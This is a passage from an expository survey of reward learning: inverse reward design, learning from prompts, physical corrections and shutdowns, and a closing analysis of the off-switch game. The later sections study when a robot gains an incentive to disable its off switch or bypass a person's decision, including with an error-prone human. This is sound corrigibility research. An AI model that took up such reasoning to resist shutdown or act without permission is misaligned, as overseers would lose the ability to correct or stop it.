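Worst-case planning can depend on where the reward's zero point is set under each hypothesis, which is usually arbitrary. If we use the familiar route as the reference and subtract its reward from both routes under each hypothesis, it always scores 0 and the shortcut scores −6 at worst, so the robot still takes the familiar route. If we use the shortcut as the reference instead, it always scores 0 and the familiar route scores −12 at worst, when the new terrain turns out to be valuable. The robot then drives over the new terrain, even though its beliefs haven't changed.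 A worst-case planner chooses the reference option unless some alternative has a higher reward under every hypothesis. Planning by expected reward avoids this problem, because subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change the ranking of their averages.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- With the robot's starting state as the reference, a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is.
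- With the average features from training as the reference, it tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- The last option corrects for the total reward available under each θ, which favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives whatever θ is.

The training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava. The researchers expected the right default to vary between situations, so a designer who wants a cautious robot also has to decide which default is safe.

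The robot could look for the worst reward over a whole trajectory or separately for each step. Judging each step separately is more pessimistic, because the worst case for each square can come from a different θ. It was also much more reliable, because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards to represent its belief. Judging a whole trajectory requires one sampled reward that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once, whereas judging each step requires only one suitable sample for each kind.

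A robot that avoids lava because it might be terrible will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot's belief about the intended reward to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer next than for making the robot cautious.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

Two projects in 2018 used the same likelihood to collect more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) wanted to make rewards easier to write. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the robot's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment. They then multiplied the likelihoods together and had the robot plan with the posterior mean.

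They tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people programming a simulated robot arm to move near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant saw the trajectory that a hidden true reward would produce and tried to reproduce it by setting reward weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward a robot loses by not behaving optimally. Participants also found it easier.

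Some of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the inference to the jointly written rewards. In the grid world, this lowered the regret from the joint rewards, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In follow-up studies in the grid world, separate rewards had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer had to set every weight each time. Separate design saved significant time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

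Rewards took longer to tune in environments where few of them produced the desired behaviour, but these environments led to lower regret. This follows from the sum over proxies, because a proxy is stronger evidence about the intended reward if most others would have produced different behaviour.

The participants were shown the right behaviour, which real designers have to decide for themselves. Because the robot plans with the mean reward, it has no protection against terrain missing from every environment.

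*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different gap, which is that a finished proxy shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in training, but not how she ranks the others. In the paper's example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The assistant can discover the omission by asking her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers, one of which leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, although neither flight is the one she wants.

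With a perfectly reliable designer and five possible proxies, the original method has at most five outcomes. Pairwise questions can reveal the full ranking of the proxies, which has 120 possible orders. They also make the likelihood easier to compute, because the sum includes only the options in the question.

The robot asks the question it expects to learn the most from. It calculates how uncertain it is about Alice's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. Without the subtraction, it would favour questions that Alice answers almost at random.

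Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on choices among 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid. Both tasks had 20 features and, in most experiments, a million candidate rewards. The researchers asked 20 questions per run and measured regret in 100 new environments. Even small questions picked at random did better than the original method after as few as five answers, and deliberately selected questions did better still. A quick procedure that built each question one option at a time did as well as a search over 10,000 random questions.

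In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the questions used only simple weighted sums. The robot could still learn the true reward if its hypotheses allowed for combinations; otherwise, it became confident and performed badly.

The simulated designers answered according to the likelihood the robot assumed, with the same β of 0.5, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that questions of this kind can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava.

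### Knowing what the designer had in mind

All these methods assume that the robot knows which environments the designer was considering. If the robot is wrong about this, a written reward can be worse than no evidence. Suppose Alice's proxy sends the robot across lava because she never thought about lava, but the robot believes she tested the proxy on a map with lava. The robot initially thinks the lava is equally likely to be harmful, making crossing worth −5, or harmless, making crossing worth 3. Going round is worth 1 either way. If half of all proxies lead to each route and β = 1, the robot ends up 99.7% sure that the lava is harmless.

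The opposite mistake is less dangerous for a cautious robot. If Alice did test with lava but the robot doesn't know it, the robot ignores useful information and takes some needless detours. A risk-averse robot that is unsure what its designer saw should therefore lean towards assuming she saw less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar assumption throughout, that given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent actually faces.

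In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the objection to designers who also have false beliefs about the environment. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Any reward that makes the robot press the switch the designer thinks is safe will send it to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward to infer, and that the robot should try to satisfy the designer's expectations about which states it visits.

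The example works only if the reward attaches to the switches. A designer who could reward the safe end state itself would get the right behaviour whichever switch led there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also define the training environment as the one in which the designer believes the robot will operate, which allows for mistaken beliefs. The remaining objection is the practical one that the robot has to know what those beliefs are.

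Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their approach with a version of inverse reward design in five kinds of grid world. The designer was wrong about some detail, such as where the obstacles were. The inverse reward design robot violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the task. Their own robot asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions and violated none, which the method guarantees by design. But their version of inverse reward design did not compute a posterior. It assigned fixed rewards to states that might be goals or might be forbidden, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the original would perform. Their own method assumes that the robot knows the designer's mistaken model of the world.

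A more promising answer is to let the robot choose the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot propose a new environment after each proxy, picking the one from which it expected to learn most about θ. The designer then revised the proxy to work there too. Because the robot supplied the environment, it knows which one the designer was considering. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than waiting for the designer to run into failures. The method can also expose features that were missing at first, which Mindermann and colleagues' questions can't do. But the robot can only propose environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if conditions after deployment are drastically different, the car may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

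### Written instructions to language models

People now give many of their goals to language models in ordinary sentences. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same distinction here, treating the prompt as the proxy and the user's intent as the true reward. A prompt leaves out requirements the user took for granted and options the user had already rejected, so an agent can follow the prompt's wording and still violate the user's intent.

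Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built an agent that keeps several hypotheses about what the user wants, written as sentences. These can change during the conversation: "buy cake ingredients" may become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". In one version, a language model compares candidate sets of goals in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation, and the agent acts on the sets that win often enough. In shopping, household and coding tasks, the agent matched users' intentions better than agents without explicit goal tracking. Language models simulated the users and graded the results, with human ratings as a check.

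This is looser than Bayes' rule. Several sets of goals can have high win rates at once, and the language model evaluates the hypotheses directly, without a likelihood in which a designer could specify what the user had in mind. An earlier version, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), used a Bayesian update, with a likelihood for the dialogue under each candidate goal.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can recover goals that a user left out. They generated 500 planning problems in which a simulated person held false beliefs about the robot's starting situation and had stated only some of their goals. The models saw the stated goals, the plan the person expected, the true situation, and the situation the person imagined. None of the models asked a question unless told to.

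When the researchers did tell the models to ask questions, the results were mixed. Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter model, identified exactly the right goals in 47% of block-stacking problems, up from 11%. Qwen, of similar size, fell from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers. Across all five kinds of problem, Qwen included goals the person didn't have in 11% of its answers when it didn't ask questions and 36% when it did. Another language model played the person. It sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, so the gains and losses partly reflect its answers.

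How much to read into an instruction also depends on who wrote it. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compared a speaker who leaves out what the context makes obvious with a literal speaker, for whom the obvious reading is often wrong. With the first speaker, GPT chose the contextual reading of incomplete instructions 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. When feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, GPT dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, but Claude stayed at 92.4%. Like Claude, some people keep the contextual reading and only become less confident in it.

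A model can also infer the intent and fail to use it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could read a sender's unstated goal from a language model's internal activations even when the model's reply followed only the literal wording. Shifting the activations along a closely related direction worked as well as an explicit instruction at making the model act on the goal.

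## A physical correction as evidence

People who can't write down what they want can sometimes show it by physically moving the robot. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, holding it so high that it would break if it slipped. The person sitting at the table pushes the arm down.

Most controllers for robots that work near people treat this push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common kind, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path. It gives way under the person's hand, which keeps them safe, but returns to the plan when they let go. The person therefore has to hold the mug down all the way to the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The push is then evidence about θ, and the robot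 should change the rest of its movement accordingly.

Treating the push as a disturbance amounts to assuming that it is equally probable under every θ. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed instead that people tend to push in directions that raise the intended reward.

### From a push to a trajectory

The exact likelihood of a push depends on the reward that could follow if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. Computing this for even one θ means solving a planning problem, and the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing its arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treated the push as a rough indication of a whole trajectory the person would prefer, which the robot can compare with the one it planned.

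To get this trajectory, the robot spreads the push smoothly over the plan:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_R is the planned trajectory and ξ_H the deformed one. U contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, μ sets the size of the deformation, and the matrix A determines how far it spreads. Suppose the plan has three points, each 40 cm above the table, between its fixed ends. With a simple A that ties each point to its neighbours, a push that lowers the middle point by 20 cm lowers the other two by 10 cm. If A didn't tie the points together, only the middle one would move, and the new trajectory would have a spike.

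### From the trajectory to an update

The likelihood is the usual noisily rational one with β = 1, plus a penalty for effort, because people prefer small pushes:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

The integral covers every trajectory the person could have indicated, and it has no simple formula. Bajcsy and colleagues replaced the exponent inside it with a quadratic expansion around the robot's plan and treated the plan as the peak. The integral then reduces to exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)) times a factor they took to be constant. Writing ΔΦ for Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), the change in feature totals, this leaves

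P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

They also assumed a Gaussian prior, centred on the robot's initial estimate θ̂₀ with variance α. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking logarithms gives

log b′(θ) = θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖²/(2α) + constant

The effort penalty has gone into the constant because it doesn't contain θ. Instead of keeping the whole posterior, the robot keeps only its most probable point. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂₀)/α = 0, so the new estimate is

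θ̂₁ = θ̂₀ + αΔΦ

If the push lowers the plan's total height by 0.4 metres and α is 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot plans again with the new weights and carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip, including over a second table, where the person hasn't yet had a chance to correct it.

These approximations discard the part of the evidence that is in the likelihood's denominator, as dropping the sum over proxies would in inverse reward design. The quadratic expansion treats the plan as already the best trajectory under θ, although the person pushed because it wasn't. It also makes the log-likelihood linear in θ, so the posterior is a Gaussian with a new centre but the same width as the prior, and the belief never narrows however often the person pushes.

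The robot also counts every time step of a push as independent evidence, so a longer push tends to change the weights more. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) objects that successive corrections are often connected. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop and then pushes it down because the first push raised it, the robot should interpret the two pushes together.

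### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 10 people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: tilting the cup, carrying it too high, or passing over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the movement they wanted and asked them to guide the arm to it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control alone.

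With the learning robot, participants pushed with less total force and for less time, and the robot's movements were closer to the desired ones. All three differences were highly significant. The statistics seem to treat the 120 trials as independent although they came from only 10 people, which overstates the certainty. But the survey, which the researchers analysed by person, also showed large differences on three of its four topics:

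| Survey topic (1–7, higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Participants found the learning robot no more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

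The robot had to learn only one weight per task, for a feature the researchers had chosen. The study did not test whether the robot should apply what it learned to later tasks. The baseline was also easy to beat, because a robot that never changes its plan is bound to need pushing throughout.

A more demanding baseline is a robot that adopts the deformed trajectory as its new plan but does not update θ. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, simulated both robots carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot that updated θ avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while the baseline needed more because each push changed its plan only locally. In another simulation, they compared the point estimate with a full belief over two possible values of θ. When the simulated person behaved as the robot assumed, normalised regret was 0.62 with the point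 estimate and 0.55 with the belief.

### Pushes with side effects

A robot arm with seven joints is hard to push in a way that changes only one aspect of its motion. If a push meant to lower the mug also tilts it, the update treats the tilt as intended and raises the weight on tilting. The person then has to push again to undo this.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that the person means to change one feature at a time. At each time step, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Which feature changed most depends on how the features are scaled, so the researchers normalised them. In one simulation, the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident. They had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

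The researchers then compared the two rules in a study with 12 people. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, a robot using this rule kept the angle closer to what the person wanted but learned the height less accurately, perhaps because it ignored height whenever the angle had changed more.

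Participants made fewer corrections that moved a weight in the wrong direction, and they reported having less to undo. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they were no more likely to feel they had taught the robot successfully. The researchers had told them which rule the robot was using, and this may have influenced their ratings.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Suppose the person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop that stands near a table. A robot that keeps only a point estimate of the reward may learn to avoid both. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, wanted the robot to be confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure whether it should avoid the table.

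They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. The robot predicts the feature totals of the best trajectory under its current estimate, and treats the corrected trajectory's totals as a noisy measurement of what the person wants. The update has almost the same form as before:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + KΔΦ

A matrix K replaces the fixed α. The robot recalculates K after each correction from how uncertain it is about θ, how noisy it expects corrections to be, and how much the best trajectory's features would change if θ changed. With a single weight, a starting variance of 1, a noise variance of 1 and features that change one for one with θ, K is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. The variance shrinks to the same values, so the belief now narrows with each correction. If the laptop is too far from the arm's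 path to affect the plan, K is close to zero for the laptop's weight and the robot learns almost nothing about laptops.

The narrowing requires a stronger assumption. This robot assumes that the person is aiming for the best trajectory and misses by random noise, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot assumes only that a correction improves the plan.

Losey and O'Malley simulated people who violated this assumption by moving only the worst point of the trajectory, and only part of the way. The Kalman filter still learned faster than the fixed step. When the robot already understood one feature but not the other, it did better still if it used its uncertainty to choose where to start and where to put the laptop and table. They also showed how a robot could plan cautiously once corrections stop, by planning for a pessimistic θ within one standard deviation of its estimate. They did not test any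 of this with real people.

### Saying why

A push shows how the person wants the arm to move, but not why. Similarly, someone who steers a car away from a traffic cone may want to avoid cones or to change lanes. They may also care about something that none of the robot's features describe, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) study in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the person explain the correction in words, such as "Stay far from the cones!"

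A language model reads the sentence together with the change in features that the push caused. It picks out the relevant features, suggests a shift m for each weight, and gives its confidence, which the method converts into a variance v. Treating the suggestion as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants, and combining it with the push and a Gaussian prior, gives the change in each weight:

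v/(α + v) × αΔΦ + α/(α + v) × m

This is a weighted average of the step the push alone would have produced and the step the language model suggests. When the language model is confident, v is small and its suggestion dominates. After a vague "Be careful", v is large and the push counts for more. For features the sentence doesn't concern, α is tiny, so their weights barely move. This serves the same purpose as the one-at-a-time rule without assuming that the person cares about only one feature.

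In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when language only selected the features to update, and 0.08 with the full method. Fifteen people then taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. The full method learned their weights more accurately than pushes or language alone, and the participants ranked it highest. They found it easier to understand than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers reported that processing each correction took about three to six seconds, which is slow for a car approaching a cone.

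*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person move objects in the scene, such as the laptop, instead of moving the arm. Mehta and Losey combine corrections with other kinds of feedback in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections determine only the directions in which the robot may adjust its movements. A separate task reward determines the adjustments, so the robot never treats the correction itself as the right answer.

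### What a correction adds to a stop

A stop implies only that standing still is better than the robot's plan, whereas a push also indicates a better trajectory, which the person chose from many.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person finding the mug too high, too tilted or too close. If the person would be equally likely to press the off switch in each case, a press leaves all three probabilities at 1/3. If the person would push downward with probability 0.8 when the mug is too high and 0.1 otherwise, a downward push raises the probability of "too high" to 0.8. The push also shows the robot a better action, though not necessarily the best one.

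A shutdown can still be stronger evidence against the plan than a push. In the rug example, the push multiplied the odds of a severe penalty versus no penalty by 3.7. The shutdown multiplied them by 8.2, because it implied that crossing was worse than doing nothing.

The timing of a correction also provides information, as the timing of a stop can. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it moved objects. One model learned by comparing the corrected path with the plan it replaced. Another used only what the robot did before the person intervened, and assumed that its behaviour had been getting steadily worse. Both could infer the intended goal, but the first was more accurate, scoring 0.07 against the second's 0.16 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The second was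 better at predicting when a person would intervene.

The researchers trained both models using the true goals, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. The participants also knew they could correct the arm after interrupting it. If their only option had been to switch it off, they might have waited longer.

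## Turning the robot off as evidence

A robot may be able to learn something about θ when a person switches it off. It does not follow that a robot which expects to learn this way has a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot that would draw the right conclusions from a shutdown could still disable the switch beforehand if it expected to do more good that way.

### The likelihood of "off"

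Jeon and colleagues treat a shutdown as a choice of one trajectory, in which the robot stands still, over another, in which it finishes its plan. Dividing the top and bottom of the usual likelihood by its numerator gives

P(off | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r_θ(plan) − r_θ(stop))))

The two trajectories are identical up to the moment of the press. If the total reward is a sum over time steps, the rewards before that moment cancel out, leaving only the comparison between the rest of the plan and standing still. Suppose the robot knocks over a vase and heads for the kitchen, and the person switches it off to sweep up the pieces. With this likelihood, the robot concludes that going to the kitchen was a bad idea and learns nothing about whether it should avoid knocking over vases.

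The model also assumes that the person knows the robot's plan. Someone who sees an arm swing towards them may reasonably turn the robot off to prevent a collision that the plan would have avoided. The robot then wrongly treats the shutdown as evidence that its plan was bad.

Not pressing the switch is also a choice, so it is evidence in favour of the plan. But the formula covers a single decision, so a designer has to specify how many decisions a person has made while doing nothing. Suppose the person would press the switch with probability 0.1 under one θ and 0.3 under another. One decision not to press multiplies the odds in favour of the first θ by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If the person decides afresh every second, a minute without a press multiplies the odds by about 3.5 million.

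### A model of when people stop a robot

Baur and colleagues treat the timing explicitly in *MAVRL*, their method for learning from several kinds of feedback. They start with the shortfall of each action:

δ_θ(s, a) = max_b Q_θ(s, b) − Q_θ(s, a)

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the expected return under θ if the robot takes action a in state s and acts perfectly from then on. The best available action has a shortfall of zero. The chance that the person stops the robot at step τ, if they haven't already, rises with the accumulated shortfall:

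h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) δ_θ(s_t, a_t))

The sum runs over all steps t up to τ. A larger λ describes a less forgiving person, and ρ, which is at most 1, is the share of a mistake that still counts one step later. For the person to stop the robot at step τ, they must have let it continue at every earlier step:

P(stop at τ | θ) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(τ − 1)) × h(τ)

If the recording ends without a stop, the likelihood is the product of the (1 − h) terms for all its steps. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, because the person might have stopped the robot later.

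Suppose the household robot takes one step on bare floor and then two on the rug, moving a little slowly throughout. A person who cares only about the rug would assign these steps shortfalls of 0, 1 and 1. A person who cares only about speed would assign each a shortfall of 0.1. Let λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and let the robot start with even odds between these two kinds of person.

| What happens | Probability if the person cares about the rug | Probability if the person cares about speed | Belief in "rug" afterwards |
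|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Stop at step 2 | 0.632 | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Stop at step 3 | 0.286 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| No stop | 0.082 | 0.654 | 0.11 |

Stopping the robot at step 2 is stronger evidence that the person cares about the rug than stopping it at step 3, because someone who cared would probably have stopped it at its first step onto the rug. Letting the robot walk without interruption is strong evidence that the person doesn't mind.

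This model is based on what the robot has already done, so the shutdown after the vase broke would count as evidence about the vase. It also doesn't require the person to know the robot's plan. But each shortfall is calculated as if the robot will act perfectly from then on, so a robot on its way to break a vase has almost no shortfall while it can still turn aside with little loss of reward. Jeon and colleagues' likelihood better describes someone who stops the robot early because they can see where it is heading.

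The first row of the table shows a more serious weakness. In this model, nobody ever stops a robot that has made no mistakes. If a person who cares about the rug hits the switch by accident at step 1, the robot assigns zero probability to the person caring about the rug, and no later evidence can raise it. Jeon and colleagues' likelihood allows for an accidental stop whenever β is finite. A designer could fix Baur and colleagues' model by adding a small constant probability of a stop.

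In Baur and colleagues' simulations, ρ was 0.1, so a mistake kept a tenth of its weight after one step and a hundredth after two. The simulated people therefore reacted mostly to the robot's latest action, and we can learn little from the simulations about whether people lose patience gradually.

### What a stop leaves open

With a linear reward, Jeon and colleagues' likelihood depends on the reward parameter θ only through the number θ·(Φ(plan) − Φ(stop)). Any two values of θ that give the same number make the shutdown equally likely.

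Suppose the rest of the robot's plan would earn 3 for reaching the door, but would cross two squares of rug and pass close to a sleeping dog. Under one hypothesis, each square of rug has a weight of −2 and the dog has a weight of 0. Under another, the dog has a weight of −4 and the rug has a weight of 0. The plan is worth −1 under both hypotheses, and standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, the probability of a shutdown is therefore 0.73 under both, so a shutdown doesn't change the robot's odds between them.

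The robot can learn more the next day, when the dog is elsewhere. Crossing the rug is now worth −1 under the rug hypothesis and 3 under the dog hypothesis, an average of 1, so the robot sets off. The probability of the dog hypothesis rises to 0.78 if the person lets it cross, and the probability of the rug hypothesis rises to 0.94 if the person stops it again. A stop that can't identify which feature the person objected to on its own can do so when combined with a second observation in which one feature is present without the other.

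Unlike a push, a stop provides no direct information about what the robot should have done. The probability of the shutdown is the same whether going round the rug is worth 10 or −10. Baur and colleagues similarly found that the rewards their method learned from stops marked bad regions clearly but gave little guidance about where to go instead.

A shutdown also gives the robot almost no evidence about whether its plan was bad or catastrophic. With β = 1, the person shuts the robot down with probability 0.993 if the plan is worse than standing still by 5, and with probability practically 1 if it is worse by 50, so the shutdown barely changes the relative odds of these two hypotheses. Jeon and colleagues' likelihood therefore supports only the conclusion that standing still was probably better, which is weaker than their own claim about shutdowns. To conclude that the plan was catastrophic,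 the robot needs a prior that makes catastrophe plausible, or it needs to know that the person could have pushed it but chose the switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot with a fixed goal usually achieves more of it by staying on, even if nobody programs it to value its own survival. They cite Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

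The problem can be reduced to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, compared with 0 if the robot is off. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to switch it off or let it go ahead. Or it can switch itself off.

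| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would press the switch | Payoff if the person would not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a small assistance game. The robot may be unsure of U because it doesn't know θ or because it lacks a fact that the person has, such as that there is broken glass on the floor. In this game, disabling the switch doesn't itself reduce the payoff, and the robot has no other way to find out about U.

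Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[U π(U)] to the robot. Subtracting the value of each alternative gives

waiting − acting = −E[U(1 − π(U))] = −P(off) × E[U | off]

waiting − switching itself off = E[U π(U)] = P(go ahead) × E[U | go ahead]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ, the robot's incentive to let the person decide, as the value of waiting for that decision minus the value of the robot's better alternative, which is either acting or switching itself off. In their slides, a robot for which waiting is worse than acting disables its switch and is dangerous. If waiting is worse than switching itself off, the robot switches itself off and is useless.

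The top line shows that the robot prefers waiting to acting exactly when a shutdown would convince it that the action was worth less than zero on average. If a shutdown would lower the robot's estimate of U but not below zero, the robot has no incentive to wait.

### If the person never makes a mistake

A perfectly rational person lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. After a shutdown, the robot therefore knows that U is negative, so waiting can't be worse than acting. After permission, it knows that U is not negative, so waiting can't be worse than switching itself off. Hence Δ ≥ 0, whatever the robot believed beforehand. If it gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching itself off. This result is the paper's first theorem.

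*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. She refuses with probability 0.4, and Rob gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice refuses 40% of the time and each refusal prevents an average loss of 20.

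Neth also considers a case in which Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so Rob still waits, but the margin has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

If Rob is certain of U, Alice's answer can't improve the outcome, and each mistake she makes lowers the payoff by the absolute value of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that waiting is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the person is perfectly rational. Even then, the robot is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already knows is best.

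### Why lightning is different

Suppose waiting exposes Rob to a lightning strike instead of Alice's judgement. The strike shuts Rob down with probability 0.4, as often as Alice would have refused. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking at once, so Rob has a reason to install a lightning rod.

Lightning strikes good and bad bookings equally often, so a strike is no evidence about U and Rob's estimate stays at 10. Alice refuses only bad bookings, so her refusal lowers his estimate to −20. In general, if the chance q of going ahead doesn't depend on U, waiting is worth qE[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting can never be better than both.

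The same argument applies if the robot has one fixed reward and treats the person as part of its environment. If the designer assigns a lower value to being off than to acting, the robot prefers to disable the switch, and if she assigns a higher one, it prefers to switch itself off. In their slides, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider adding a penalty for shutdowns that the robot initiates, but object that the designer would have to list in advance every way the robot might cause one. If the robot is uncertain about U, the designer doesn't have to balance these values, because a shutdown by the person changes the robot's estimate of U.

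### If the person makes mistakes

Alice might misread the proposal or press the wrong button. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p, however much is at stake. A correct choice earns an average of 18, as before. If she always chose wrongly, she would refuse every good hotel and accept every bad one, for an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is therefore worth

18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

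This exceeds the 10 from booking at once only if p is below 8/26, about 0.31. At that error rate, Rob's estimate of U after a refusal is 0. If Alice errs more often, Rob would still expect the booking to be worthwhile after she refused, so Rob has no reason to let her refuse.

The limit is much stricter when Rob is more confident. In the case with values from −10 to 90, the same calculation gives 40.5 − 41p for waiting and 40 for booking. Neth points out that Rob then books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. He adds that for any positive error rate, some degree of confidence will make Rob stop waiting.

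The value of waiting for a person's decision depends on which decisions she gets wrong, as well as how many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' slides include a person who consistently misjudges her own preferences. Suppose Alice accepts only hotels worth more than 20 to her. In the original example, she wrongly refuses 20% of the time, but waiting is still worth 16. If she erred at random 20% of the time, waiting would be worth only 12.8. Her consistent mistake does less harm because she never accepts a bad booking, and the good ones she refuses are worth at most 20.

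For their main analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational person, who also errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

They assume that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². Their second theorem gives the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or the rate at which the person becomes more willing to let the robot go ahead as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so C is a shutdown. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so C is permission to go ahead.

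The proof relies on a property of the Gaussian density g, that (U − μ)g(U) = −σ²g′(U). Multiplying both sides by π(U) and integrating by parts gives

E[U π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

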